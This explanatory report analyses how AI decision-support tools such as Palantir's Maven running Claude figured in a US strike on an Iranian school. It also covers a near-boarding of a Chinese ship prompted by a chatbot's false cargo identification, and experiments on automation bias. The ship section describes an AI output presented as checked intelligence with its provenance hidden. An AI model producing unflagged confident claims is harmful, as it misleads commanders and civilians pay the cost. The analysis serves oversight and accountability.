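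The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that American forces had a duty to take every practicable step to check what the building was, and that their failure to do so "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg mostly described what people believed. Their account and the mission's can both be right, because people can sincerely believe that a building is military without having done enough to find out.

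### How the record stayed wrong

The Defense Intelligence Agency's military label dated from when the site was still part of the naval base, as Just Security explains. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 they showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly and had its own website.

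In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. A letter from Sen. Tim Kaine's office (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

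These later reviews may have made matters worse. An officer might well be suspicious of a label that nobody has touched for ten years but trust one that several people have reviewed, even if the reviewers did little more than reread the entry and added no evidence.

Newer pictures might not have been enough either. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier, which would date it to about 2019, but the soccer pitch was already visible in 2018. Either the imagery was older or less clear than that suggests, or nobody checked it to see whether the building was still military. According to Newser's summary, the Washington Post's sources said the military had categorised the building as a factory and may have confused it with a nearby arms depot.

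The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. In 2020, GAO said the database had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. At least two of the tools analysts use to record remarks about images have historically had no link to MIDB.

Such gaps are worst in places where the United States does not expect to fight. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the Pentagon set out to update several thousand targets there. Updating the critical ones alone took more than a year, while planners had only days before the war with Iran.

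### What Maven does

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to fuse intelligence and prepare targets. The software combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture, which officers can use to choose targets and coordinate an operation. During the war with Iran, it ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that users see little of the complex processing underneath such models because they can work with them in ordinary language.

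Maven is a decision-support system, so people review what it proposes. It comes after the raw intelligence and before most of the human checks. In the case of Minab:

1. The database listed the site as an IRGC facility.
2. That record went into Maven along with other potential targets. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list, because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.
3. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
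4. The recommendation went through the rest of the kill chain, which traditionally includes imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders.
5. Launch crews fired the missiles.

The New Indian Express notes that nothing published so far shows that the software chose the school by itself. Nor do published accounts explain how the site came to be recommended. A recommendation of this kind depends both on how much an attack on an IRGC naval facility would help on the first day and on whether the building is in fact one. Software can estimate the benefit well while treating the building's identity as given. An officer who sees a target near the top of a list may assume from its rank that somebody has established what it is.

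Maven also saved time. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that once took hours or days into seconds. He added, in words close to the Pentagon's policy on human judgment, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

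### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks calculates that this left about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is a fair measure of the pace of the strikes, but it understates the time available for a target like the school, which Centcom had selected before the war began. The New Indian Express reports that planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

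Ten teams of reviewers working 12 hours a day for five days could have spent 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That is far longer than the 20 seconds one officer described in Gaza, and long enough to look at a recent satellite image. So although haste made a careful check less likely, one may still have been possible.

If Maven saved a team five hours of preparing lists, the team could have spent those hours checking images and analysts' remarks. According to the officials, the order for a rapid and very large attack compressed the schedule instead. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from haste in an emergency, especially when a country starts the operation by choice.

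### Who was supposed to notice?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, with some expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

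These statements are compatible. If nobody designed Maven to detect outdated intelligence, staff who trusted it to do so were relying on a check that did not exist. Palantir's reply may show that its software did not malfunction, but it also strengthens the case that its users were overconfident.

The officials apparently did not say how many people had this expectation or whether any of them handled the Minab target. It is also unclear why anybody expected it. They may have assumed that software that combines 150 inputs would detect a conflict between two of them, but combining data is a different task from comparing it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract's terms. This is not surprising, since an officer preparing targets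 has probably never read the contract.

Several groups could each have believed that another group was doing the checking. In the table below, the rows on Centcom's staff and Palantir are based on the reporting, and the others are guesses about what a reasonable person might have thought.

| Who | What they could assume |
|---|---|
| The analyst who wrote the 2019 remark | The people who maintain the database will see it |
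| Analysts who later reviewed the building | An earlier reviewer would have corrected a wrong label |
| Centcom staff using Maven | The software flags old or inconsistent records |
| Palantir | The government checks its own data |
| Lawyers and commanders | Somebody has already confirmed what the building is |

These assumptions are understandable, and a large organisation could not function if everyone rechecked everything. But they become more tempting as the number of other checks grows. Skitka's students made more errors when they felt the automated aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Centcom staff could leave that responsibility to the software or to earlier or later reviewers.

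### Two reviewers and one wrong record

Two conscientious reviewers may do no better than one if they consult the same database. Suppose that 100 target records are wrong and each reviewer misses 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four errors get past both reviewers (20% of 20), but if the same entries mislead both, all 20 do. In the second case, a commander who assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated will expect only a fifth of the errors that get through.

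Most real arrangements probably fall in between. Suppose every source the reviewers can see repeats the mistake for 10 of the 100 wrong records, so no reviewer can catch it. Suppose also that each reviewer independently misses 20% of the other 90.

| Arrangement | Wrong records that get through |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 13.6 |
| Six reviewers | About 10 |
| Two reviewers and a new source that exposes half of the hidden errors | 8.8 |

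Two reviewers with one new source do better than six without it. The commander can't get below 10 errors by adding reviewers, because the remaining errors don't depend on how hard anyone looks.

The Minab record seems to have been close to the worst case. MIDB holds both the lists of potential targets and the no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. A lawyer checking whether the site was protected would therefore have been consulting the same database that listed it as military. The officers who recognised the false missile attack of 1979 had sensor data that did not pass through the faulty computer. At Minab, the nearest equivalents were the 2019 remark, a recent photograph and the school's own website, and apparently none of them reached the people who approved the strike.

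### Did anything give a warning?

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. According to Straight Arrow News, two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets.

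This is hard to reconcile with the simple account that staff trusted Maven to warn them and got no warning. The platform may not have been Maven, and the alerts may have reached commanders but not the staff who prepared the list. The two groups of anonymous sources may also disagree, or each may be describing the failure that reflects worst on somebody else.

If CNN's sources are right, people who expected a system to flag old records were partly correct, but they were wrong to think that a flag would stop the strike. "Accepted risk" may describe the commanders who saw the alerts better than overconfidence does, as it may for some Israeli commanders. But any analyst further down the chain of command who assumed that nobody would approve a flagged target would still have been overconfident.

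An invented example shows why a commander might dismiss such alerts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 target records carry a warning that they are old, and three of those 300 sites have become civilian. A commander who ignores the warnings will be right 99 times out of 100, so the alerts will soon seem useless. Yet checking all 300 sites at half an hour each would take 150 hours, or 15 hours for ten teams. The warnings would be well worth acting on, because a day or two of work could spare three civilian sites.

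Once a command has a target list, its commander can also order "target vetting", a formal procedure in which officials reassess the intelligence and look at any new images or disagreements. Vetting is optional, but one former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, according to Bloomberg's June article in the Los Angeles Times. But vetting can fail in the way just described if the reviewers see only the database and never learn that an analyst once disagreed with it.

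### The missing civilian-harm team

In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. The Biden administration then built up teams to help prevent such mistakes. They map the civilians near a target, assess whether noncombatants are likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts these teams among several improvements in American targeting, along with the use of multiple intelligence sources.

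The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismantled most of this work. ProPublica reported that around 200 people had once been assigned to it, and Bloomberg's sources said fewer than 20 remained. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few positions.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. More staff would therefore not have been enough if the planners had still left the team out.

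The cuts seem to have made a full review impractical. At half an hour per target, one adviser working ten-hour days would need 50 days to review 1,000 targets, while ten advisers could do it in five.

Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. It might have, because a specialist who starts by asking where civilians live, work and study depends less on the military label than an officer who starts from a list of IRGC facilities. But if the specialist had used MIDB to identify the buildings, the result might have been the same.

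### Would it have happened without AI?

The officials named several causes and did not choose between them. Others have put more weight on one or another.

Palantir in effect blames a human data error, and much of the evidence supports that. The label, the unconnected tool and the failed reviews all came before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations in the past year. American forces have also made terrible mistakes without such software. In 1991, they bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. If planners had worked through the database by hand in February 2026, they would have found the same wrong entry.

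Massie blamed the strike on the cuts in civilian protection. In one of his articles of impeachment against Hegseth, he argued that the strike was not "an isolated targeting failure". WOKV's *The Latest* reports that the House set his resolution aside in November, after Trump had signalled strong support for Hegseth. The vote is weak evidence of what caused the strike, because the resolution covered eight matters and most Republicans stood by Hegseth.

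The argument that AI contributed rests on speed and trust. Opinio Juris argues that when software presents a target with high confidence and institutional authority, people defer to it, which makes errors harder to detect. Without Maven, Centcom might not have been able to prepare so many targets so quickly. A slower process would have left fewer targets to check, and staff would not have expected software to do the checking. But the IRGC's navy was a priority, so even a much shorter list might have included the school.

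The strike probably would not have happened without the wrong record, but it probably could have happened without Maven. Even so, the software seems likely to have made the error more dangerous by giving people a reason not to look for it. The evidence that this stopped people from looking comes from a few anonymous officials, who were describing "some" personnel. The evidence for haste and staffing cuts is stronger, because the number of strikes is public and several outlets have reported the cuts, but it is uncertain whether more time or more staff would have saved the school.

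The inquiry could settle some of this. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators examined computer logs, targeting records and communications. They could learn from the logs whether anyone opened a recent image of the site, whether an alert appeared and who dismissed it. If nobody opened an image because Maven had shown no alert, that would be strong evidence of overreliance. The software would matter much less if several people studied a recent image and still took the site for a naval facility.

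### The unpublished inquiry

Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the investigation, which Hegseth announced in March. The general's team submitted its report in April, but it remained under review at Centcom. Common Dreams reported that one of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". Cooper told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

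In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently still not published it.

In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may be weak because the 30 days would not begin until the inquiry was finished. The Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was still going on, though Bloomberg's sources said it had been all but complete for months. The committee would also receive the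 report before the public, which might never see it.

### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well they work, because nobody has said how many wrong records they failed to catch.

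Its value will depend largely on which data it can access. With access only to MIDB, it can detect that an entry is old or contradicts itself, but not that a naval building has become a school. If it could also have searched the tools in which analysts leave remarks, it might have found the 2019 note. Some targeting experts want an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that would send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes that AI should continuously challenge targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

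Staff who expected too much of Maven before the strike may also become even less careful now that it does look for errors. The figures below are invented and start with 100 wrong records and reviewers who catch 30% of them without help.

| Situation | Automated check catches | Reviewers catch, of the rest | Wrong records that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated check | – | 30% | 70 |
| Good check, reviewers as careful as before | 60% | 30% | 28 |
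| Good check, reviewers relax | 60% | 5% | 38 |
| Weak check, reviewers relax | 20% | 5% | 76 |

A good check makes the process safer even if people rely on it heavily, but a weak one can make the process more dangerous than having no check. The benefit can also disappear if commanders respond to the better software by approving more targets. If they approve twice as many targets of the same quality, the 38 errors in the third row become 76.

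The new functions probably lower the risk if they draw on sources outside the targeting database and Centcom does not use them to justify going faster or doing without reviewers. There is not yet enough public evidence to say whether either condition holds.

Before the strike, staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence were mistaken. Maven now flags some of it, which makes it harder for staff to tell when they still need to check the intelligence themselves. It would help if the screen showed, beside each target, the date of the last image a person examined and the sources the automated check compared.

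## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board it when officials discovered that a chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

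In the Chinese ship case, a chatbot produced a new falsehood, and an analyst passed it on in a form that hid where it came from. The wrong record behind the Minab strike, by contrast, was years old.

### What reportedly happened

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and was looking at intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews's retelling of CNN's account, the analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out.

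Commanders treated the report as ordinary intelligence and planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and that the claim about the cargo was wrong, and called off the operation.

### How strong is the evidence?

CNN's sources are all anonymous. In the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, two described the boarding party, and two described the aircraft (one person described both). Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

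Other outlets soon changed these details. Ynetnews attributes the account of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for the misidentification that CNN attributed to the chatbot. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* describes the weapons components as "nuclear arms on board". Journalists made these changes even though they could all reread the same article, while an officer who receives a finished intelligence report may have no such text to check.

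CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it may or may not have been GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon has given its staff. The choice of tool may have made little difference to the error. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". But the choice could matter a lot to an investigator, because the government can probably recover logs from its own system more easily than from an outside one.

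The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon did not answer CNN, but an official sent a statement to The Daily Beast, which published it in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and said that the department remained committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

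Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, which cites "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a false but plausible output from an AI system. Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, so they are well placed to ask for the classified facts. But the letter relies on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

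The outline of the story is specific and plausible enough to take seriously. The claim about a war is one person's opinion, and nobody outside the government can check how close the forces came to boarding.

### How a guess came to look like checked intelligence

A reader of an intelligence report needs to know where a claim came from (its provenance) and how likely it is to be wrong. Both pieces of information can be lost as the claim passes from person to person. The table below is partly inference, because nobody has published the report or the orders that followed it.

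| Who | What they had | What they probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The manifest intelligence and the chatbot's answer | How the chatbot had got from one to the other |
| Readers of the report | A finished document in the usual format | That a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Planners of the interception | A ship and a reason to board it | How doubtful the reason was |
| The boarding party | Orders and a briefing | Almost everything about the evidence |

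Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had some reason to trust the format, because if people normally fill it in only after checking their sources, a report that uses it is probably accurate. But AI can produce the same format in seconds from an answer that nobody has checked, so the format is then much weaker evidence that anyone checked the sources.

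A flat statement can also hide several doubtful steps. To conclude that a ship is carrying weapons components, an analyst has to believe that the manifest is accurate, that the item is what it seems to be, and that somebody means to use it in a weapon. Many parts used in a nuclear programme, such as pumps and valves, also have ordinary industrial uses. Suppose each of the three beliefs is 80% likely given the ones before it. The conclusion is then only about 51% likely. An officer who knew that might send a drone to look at the ship or ask another agency for its opinion, but one who reads only that the ship "is carrying" the components has no reason to wait.

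The mixture of sources could have made the error harder to catch. A report that draws on a manifest, open sources and intercepted signals looks as though three kinds of evidence agree, but here the only link between them may have been the chatbot's own inference. If every source was genuine, a reviewer who only confirmed that each one existed would have found nothing wrong.

The same failure can happen without AI, as it did aboard the Vincennes, where the "F-14" label reached senior officers without the doubtful reading behind it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a programme on war games and crisis simulation at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was an Air Force intelligence officer early in her career. She told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not explain the uncertainty in their data or even ask where the data came from. But "with AI, it's so much easier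 to be confident in the assessment", she said, and much harder to see what is behind it.

Schneider was judging whether the story was believable and did not claim inside knowledge of it, but her comment explains why an analyst might not notice the problem. An analyst who works through a manifest by hand sees the entries that make no sense and the gaps that require a guess. A chatbot can skip over these and return a fluent paragraph, so the analyst never sees the problems that would normally raise doubts. TechRadar says it is unclear whether the analyst in this case knew the chatbot had introduced an error.

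Haste adds to the risk. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under more pressure to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, according to Ynetnews. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. The veteran officials also said younger analysts who are used to such tools may be more inclined to trust them. Officials said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before anyone acts on it.

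### Hidden AI and open AI

When Maven recommends a target, the officer using it knows that software is involved. She may trust it too much, but she can also discount the recommendation or ask for a person's opinion. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently had no such choice, because as far as they knew, a colleague had identified the cargo.

Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said whether the analyst had evidence in view that contradicted the chatbot. It does not describe the later readers very well, because they did not know a machine was involved and so were not deferring to one. Even a deep distrust of chatbots would not have protected them.

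Hidden use also makes it harder to learn how often AI is wrong. A headquarters might receive 1,000 reports a month, 100 of which depend on a chatbot's interpretation. If 10% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900 are wrong, there are 19 wrong reports, an overall error rate of 1.9%. An officer who applies that average to every report will underestimate the risk of error in a chatbot-based one by a factor of about five. When proposals are identified as coming from an AI system, people can at least count the bad ones.

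One remedy would be to label each claim that AI inferred and state what a person did to check it. Each summary would have to keep this label so that senior commanders see it as well as analysts. A general label such as "prepared with AI" would be too vague. The analyst reportedly used AI once to interpret evidence and once to lay out a document, and a general label would not distinguish between the two. If most analysts come to use AI for layout, most reports will carry the general label and readers will ignore it.

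The senators wrote in their letter that strong standards should ensure that no intelligence product in circulation "contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none has ever kept human errors out. A rule that every important claim must be traceable to its source is more modest, and an inspector could check whether people follow it.

### From a false report to a confrontation

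If nobody had rechecked the report, armed Americans would have boarded the ship because of a false belief, and China would have had to interpret the boarding.

Preparing to act on the report can strengthen belief in it. A pilot flying to the ship can reasonably assume that nobody would have launched the aircraft without confirming the intelligence, and the head of a boarding party who sees the aircraft overhead can assume the same. Each person takes the others' activity as evidence, although all of it stems from the same report.

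Up to this point the Americans could have changed their minds without serious consequences, and the Chinese government might not have known what they were planning. After a boarding, it would have known that American forces had seized control of a Chinese ship during a war. If Chinese officials believed the cargo was innocent, they would have thought the boarding at least as likely to be a deliberate act of pressure on China, or the start of a wider campaign against its shipping, as an honest mistake.

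The two sides could also have read the same events in opposite ways. If the crew refused to stop, the Americans might have thought the sailors were hiding something, while Beijing would have seen them as defending their ship against an unlawful attack. Finding nothing in the first hour would have proved little, since a cargo ship has many places to hide a component. A full search could take days, and Chinese leaders might have felt they had to respond sooner.

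An explanation might not have helped much, because "a chatbot misread the manifest" sounds like an excuse, and to prove it, Washington might have had to reveal which Chinese communications it had intercepted.

War would still have required several more decisions, and leaders on either side could have refused to make them. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a safer prediction than armed conflict. But the mistake would have become harder to correct at every stage. On the day the report went out, somebody could have corrected it by asking the analyst how they knew what was on the ship.

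### Did human review work?

The Maritime Executive argues that the error merely wasted resources because officials caught it in time. There are good reasons for this view. Officials looked at the underlying evidence, had the authority to stop the operation, and got their order to the forces before anyone boarded. It also makes sense to check most carefully just before a step that is hard to undo. Nobody has said what kind of aircraft were in the air, but if they were there to watch the ship, sending them may have been prudent.

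People had several earlier chances to ask where the claim came from, but apparently nobody did until the operation was about to start. Everyone who handled the report before then was also a human in the loop. If the last check depended on a sceptical officer being on duty that day, the next false report might reach someone less sceptical. The success may also encourage commanders to rely on the same check again, as officials did after the nuclear false alarms.

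The published evidence shows that the review came late, but not whether it caught the error by luck. Keating points out that CNN did not establish exactly how the error came to light. The orders for the operation would help to settle this. If they required someone to check the original intelligence before a boarding, and that check revealed the error, then a planned safeguard worked. Time-stamped messages would show who first raised a doubt and why. If an officer found the error because they happened to know the ship or recognised a chatbot's style, there would be much less reason for confidence.

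The chatbot's logs and the analyst's drafts would show where the uncertainty disappeared. If the chatbot labeled its answer tentative and AI dropped that caveat while reformatting the text, both the software and the analyst's habit of not rereading the reformatted text need fixing. If the chatbot stated the answer as fact from the start, better formatting would have made no difference.

Even a complete account of this case would not show how often such reviews succeed. Mistakes like this one are also easier to discover on a ship, where a boarding party eventually opens the containers, than after an air strike on a warehouse, which may leave nothing to identify. One of CNN's sources said that the false report was not an isolated case. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the senators asked for the inspectors general to have access to any other incidents that have not become public.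 An inspector could estimate how many errors the reviewers miss by taking a random sample of AI-assisted reports, including those that nobody had questioned, and tracing their main claims to the original evidence.

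## Experiments on whether people defer to military AI

Experiments can measure how often people defer to software, because the experimenter decides beforehand which recommendations will be wrong and then counts how many people follow them. The Minab strike and the false report about the Chinese ship can't show how often this happens, because journalists and investigators look into cases where something went wrong. Only a few researchers have run such experiments with military tasks. American cadets and Israeli military personnel were warier of AI than many critics expected, while civilians who asked a chatbot for help with reasoning puzzles accepted most of its mistakes.

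### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only people in cities. Participants decided whether a military aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times, learning after each attempt whether they were right. Then they identified ten more aircraft, with part of each picture hidden and either seven or ten seconds to answer.

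After most answers, a teammate offered an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right. Participants could then keep or change their own answer, and they changed it 23% of the time.

How often people changed their answer after hearing from the algorithm depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this by asking what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it, and which tools they had used. They estimated these rates of switching:

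| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too readily, and people who know it well can tell when to question it.

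The differences are modest, and few people had the high scores at which switching fell. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined index that ran up to about 0.9, and only 25 people in the sample answered both knowledge questions correctly. In the simpler regressions, the measured factors together explain at most 2% of the variation in switching.

Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily mean trusting a machine too much. Participants averaged 53% correct in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. They had no way to know that this adviser was right only about half the time.

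Horowitz and Kahn also report a smaller result, on whether people who had done badly in practice corrected an error or introduced one when they switched answers. About half of the switches were corrections among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. Knowing about AI seems to have helped people choose when to take advice, which matters more for calibrated trust than how often they took it.

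### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

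| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |

The second row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Its 95% confidence intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap. The switching rates in the third and fourth rows are roughly half those in the paper's summary tables, but in both sets of figures cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

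Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates of automation bias, 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for cadets. These appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the paper. Cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times. If the advice was wrong in about half of the 516 rounds, they switched in roughly 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, which matches the estimate in the table.

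The same arithmetic casts doubt on the paper's finding about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, with no significant difference between the groups. For the cadets, that is 229 rounds. But if only about 258 rounds had correct advice, the cadets rejected 89% of it. That seems implausible for cadets who got three-quarters of the practice rounds right by themselves. More likely, in most of those rounds the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant, but the totals do not fit that description. They do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

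The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. It may reflect what they learn about AI at West Point, which had made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for that year, or their expectation of using such systems in combat. But the cadets were also much better at the task, and ChatGPT became widely known in the three years between the surveys. The researchers argue that the average person's understanding of AI would not have changed enough to matter. That argument fits poorly with their view that a modest amount of exposure changes how people use AI.

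The gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, none of which had a significant effect. If lessons about AI explained the cadets' performance, one might expect participants with more background in AI to have done better too. Military training in general could be responsible, or West Point may admit people who are harder to sway. It would help to test cadets when they arrive and again after half of them have taken a course on automation bias, with the other half taking it after the second test.

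Some independent evidence supports training. Students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions after lessons on that error, but still missed problems the aid didn't report. The West Point experiment couldn't test such omissions, because every round in which participants could reconsider also contained a recommendation.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they saw the testing label, even though the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues interpret this response as a sign of good calibration, and giving more weight to an extensively tested system is sensible. But the cadets were trusting the person who wrote the label, and in a real command that trust would be justified only if somebody had tested the system on the kind of targets the cadets were looking at.

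Defense One (2026) described the cadets as less likely than the public to trust a mistaken chatbot. But the advice in this experiment was a short statement that the aircraft was friendly or hostile. A chatbot that gives reasons and answers questions might persuade more cadets.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, tests decisions closer to those that officers make in war. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

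In an experiment described by Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants assessed proposed strikes based on intelligence from either AI software or human officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from officers, but this difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, although he stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

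His main complaint is that legal scholars keep assuming, without testing it, that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. He is right that this needed testing, and a study of more than 2,000 military personnel is a serious test. The results count against any claim that soldiers simply find machines more authoritative than people.

But the comparison is between two sources of intelligence, and reviewers could trust both too much. Suppose participants approved 80% of the strikes that human officers proposed and 70% of those that the software proposed. That would show an aversion to the algorithm, yet if half of the software's targets were wrong, participants would have approved at least 20 mistaken strikes for every 100 it proposed. Shereshevsky's essay gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and an aversion of two percentage points would have very different consequences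 from one of 30.

The participants' caution also may not have been a mistake. An officer may be right to demand more evidence when they know less about how software reached its conclusion and expect many civilians to die if that conclusion is wrong.

The officers who described approving Lavender's names in seconds were doing a different task from the people in these experiments. Someone who considers a few scenarios for a study can give each one more thought than someone with dozens of names to clear before the end of a shift. A reader commenting on Schneier's post also wondered whether people behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them, and they probably do, at least to some extent.

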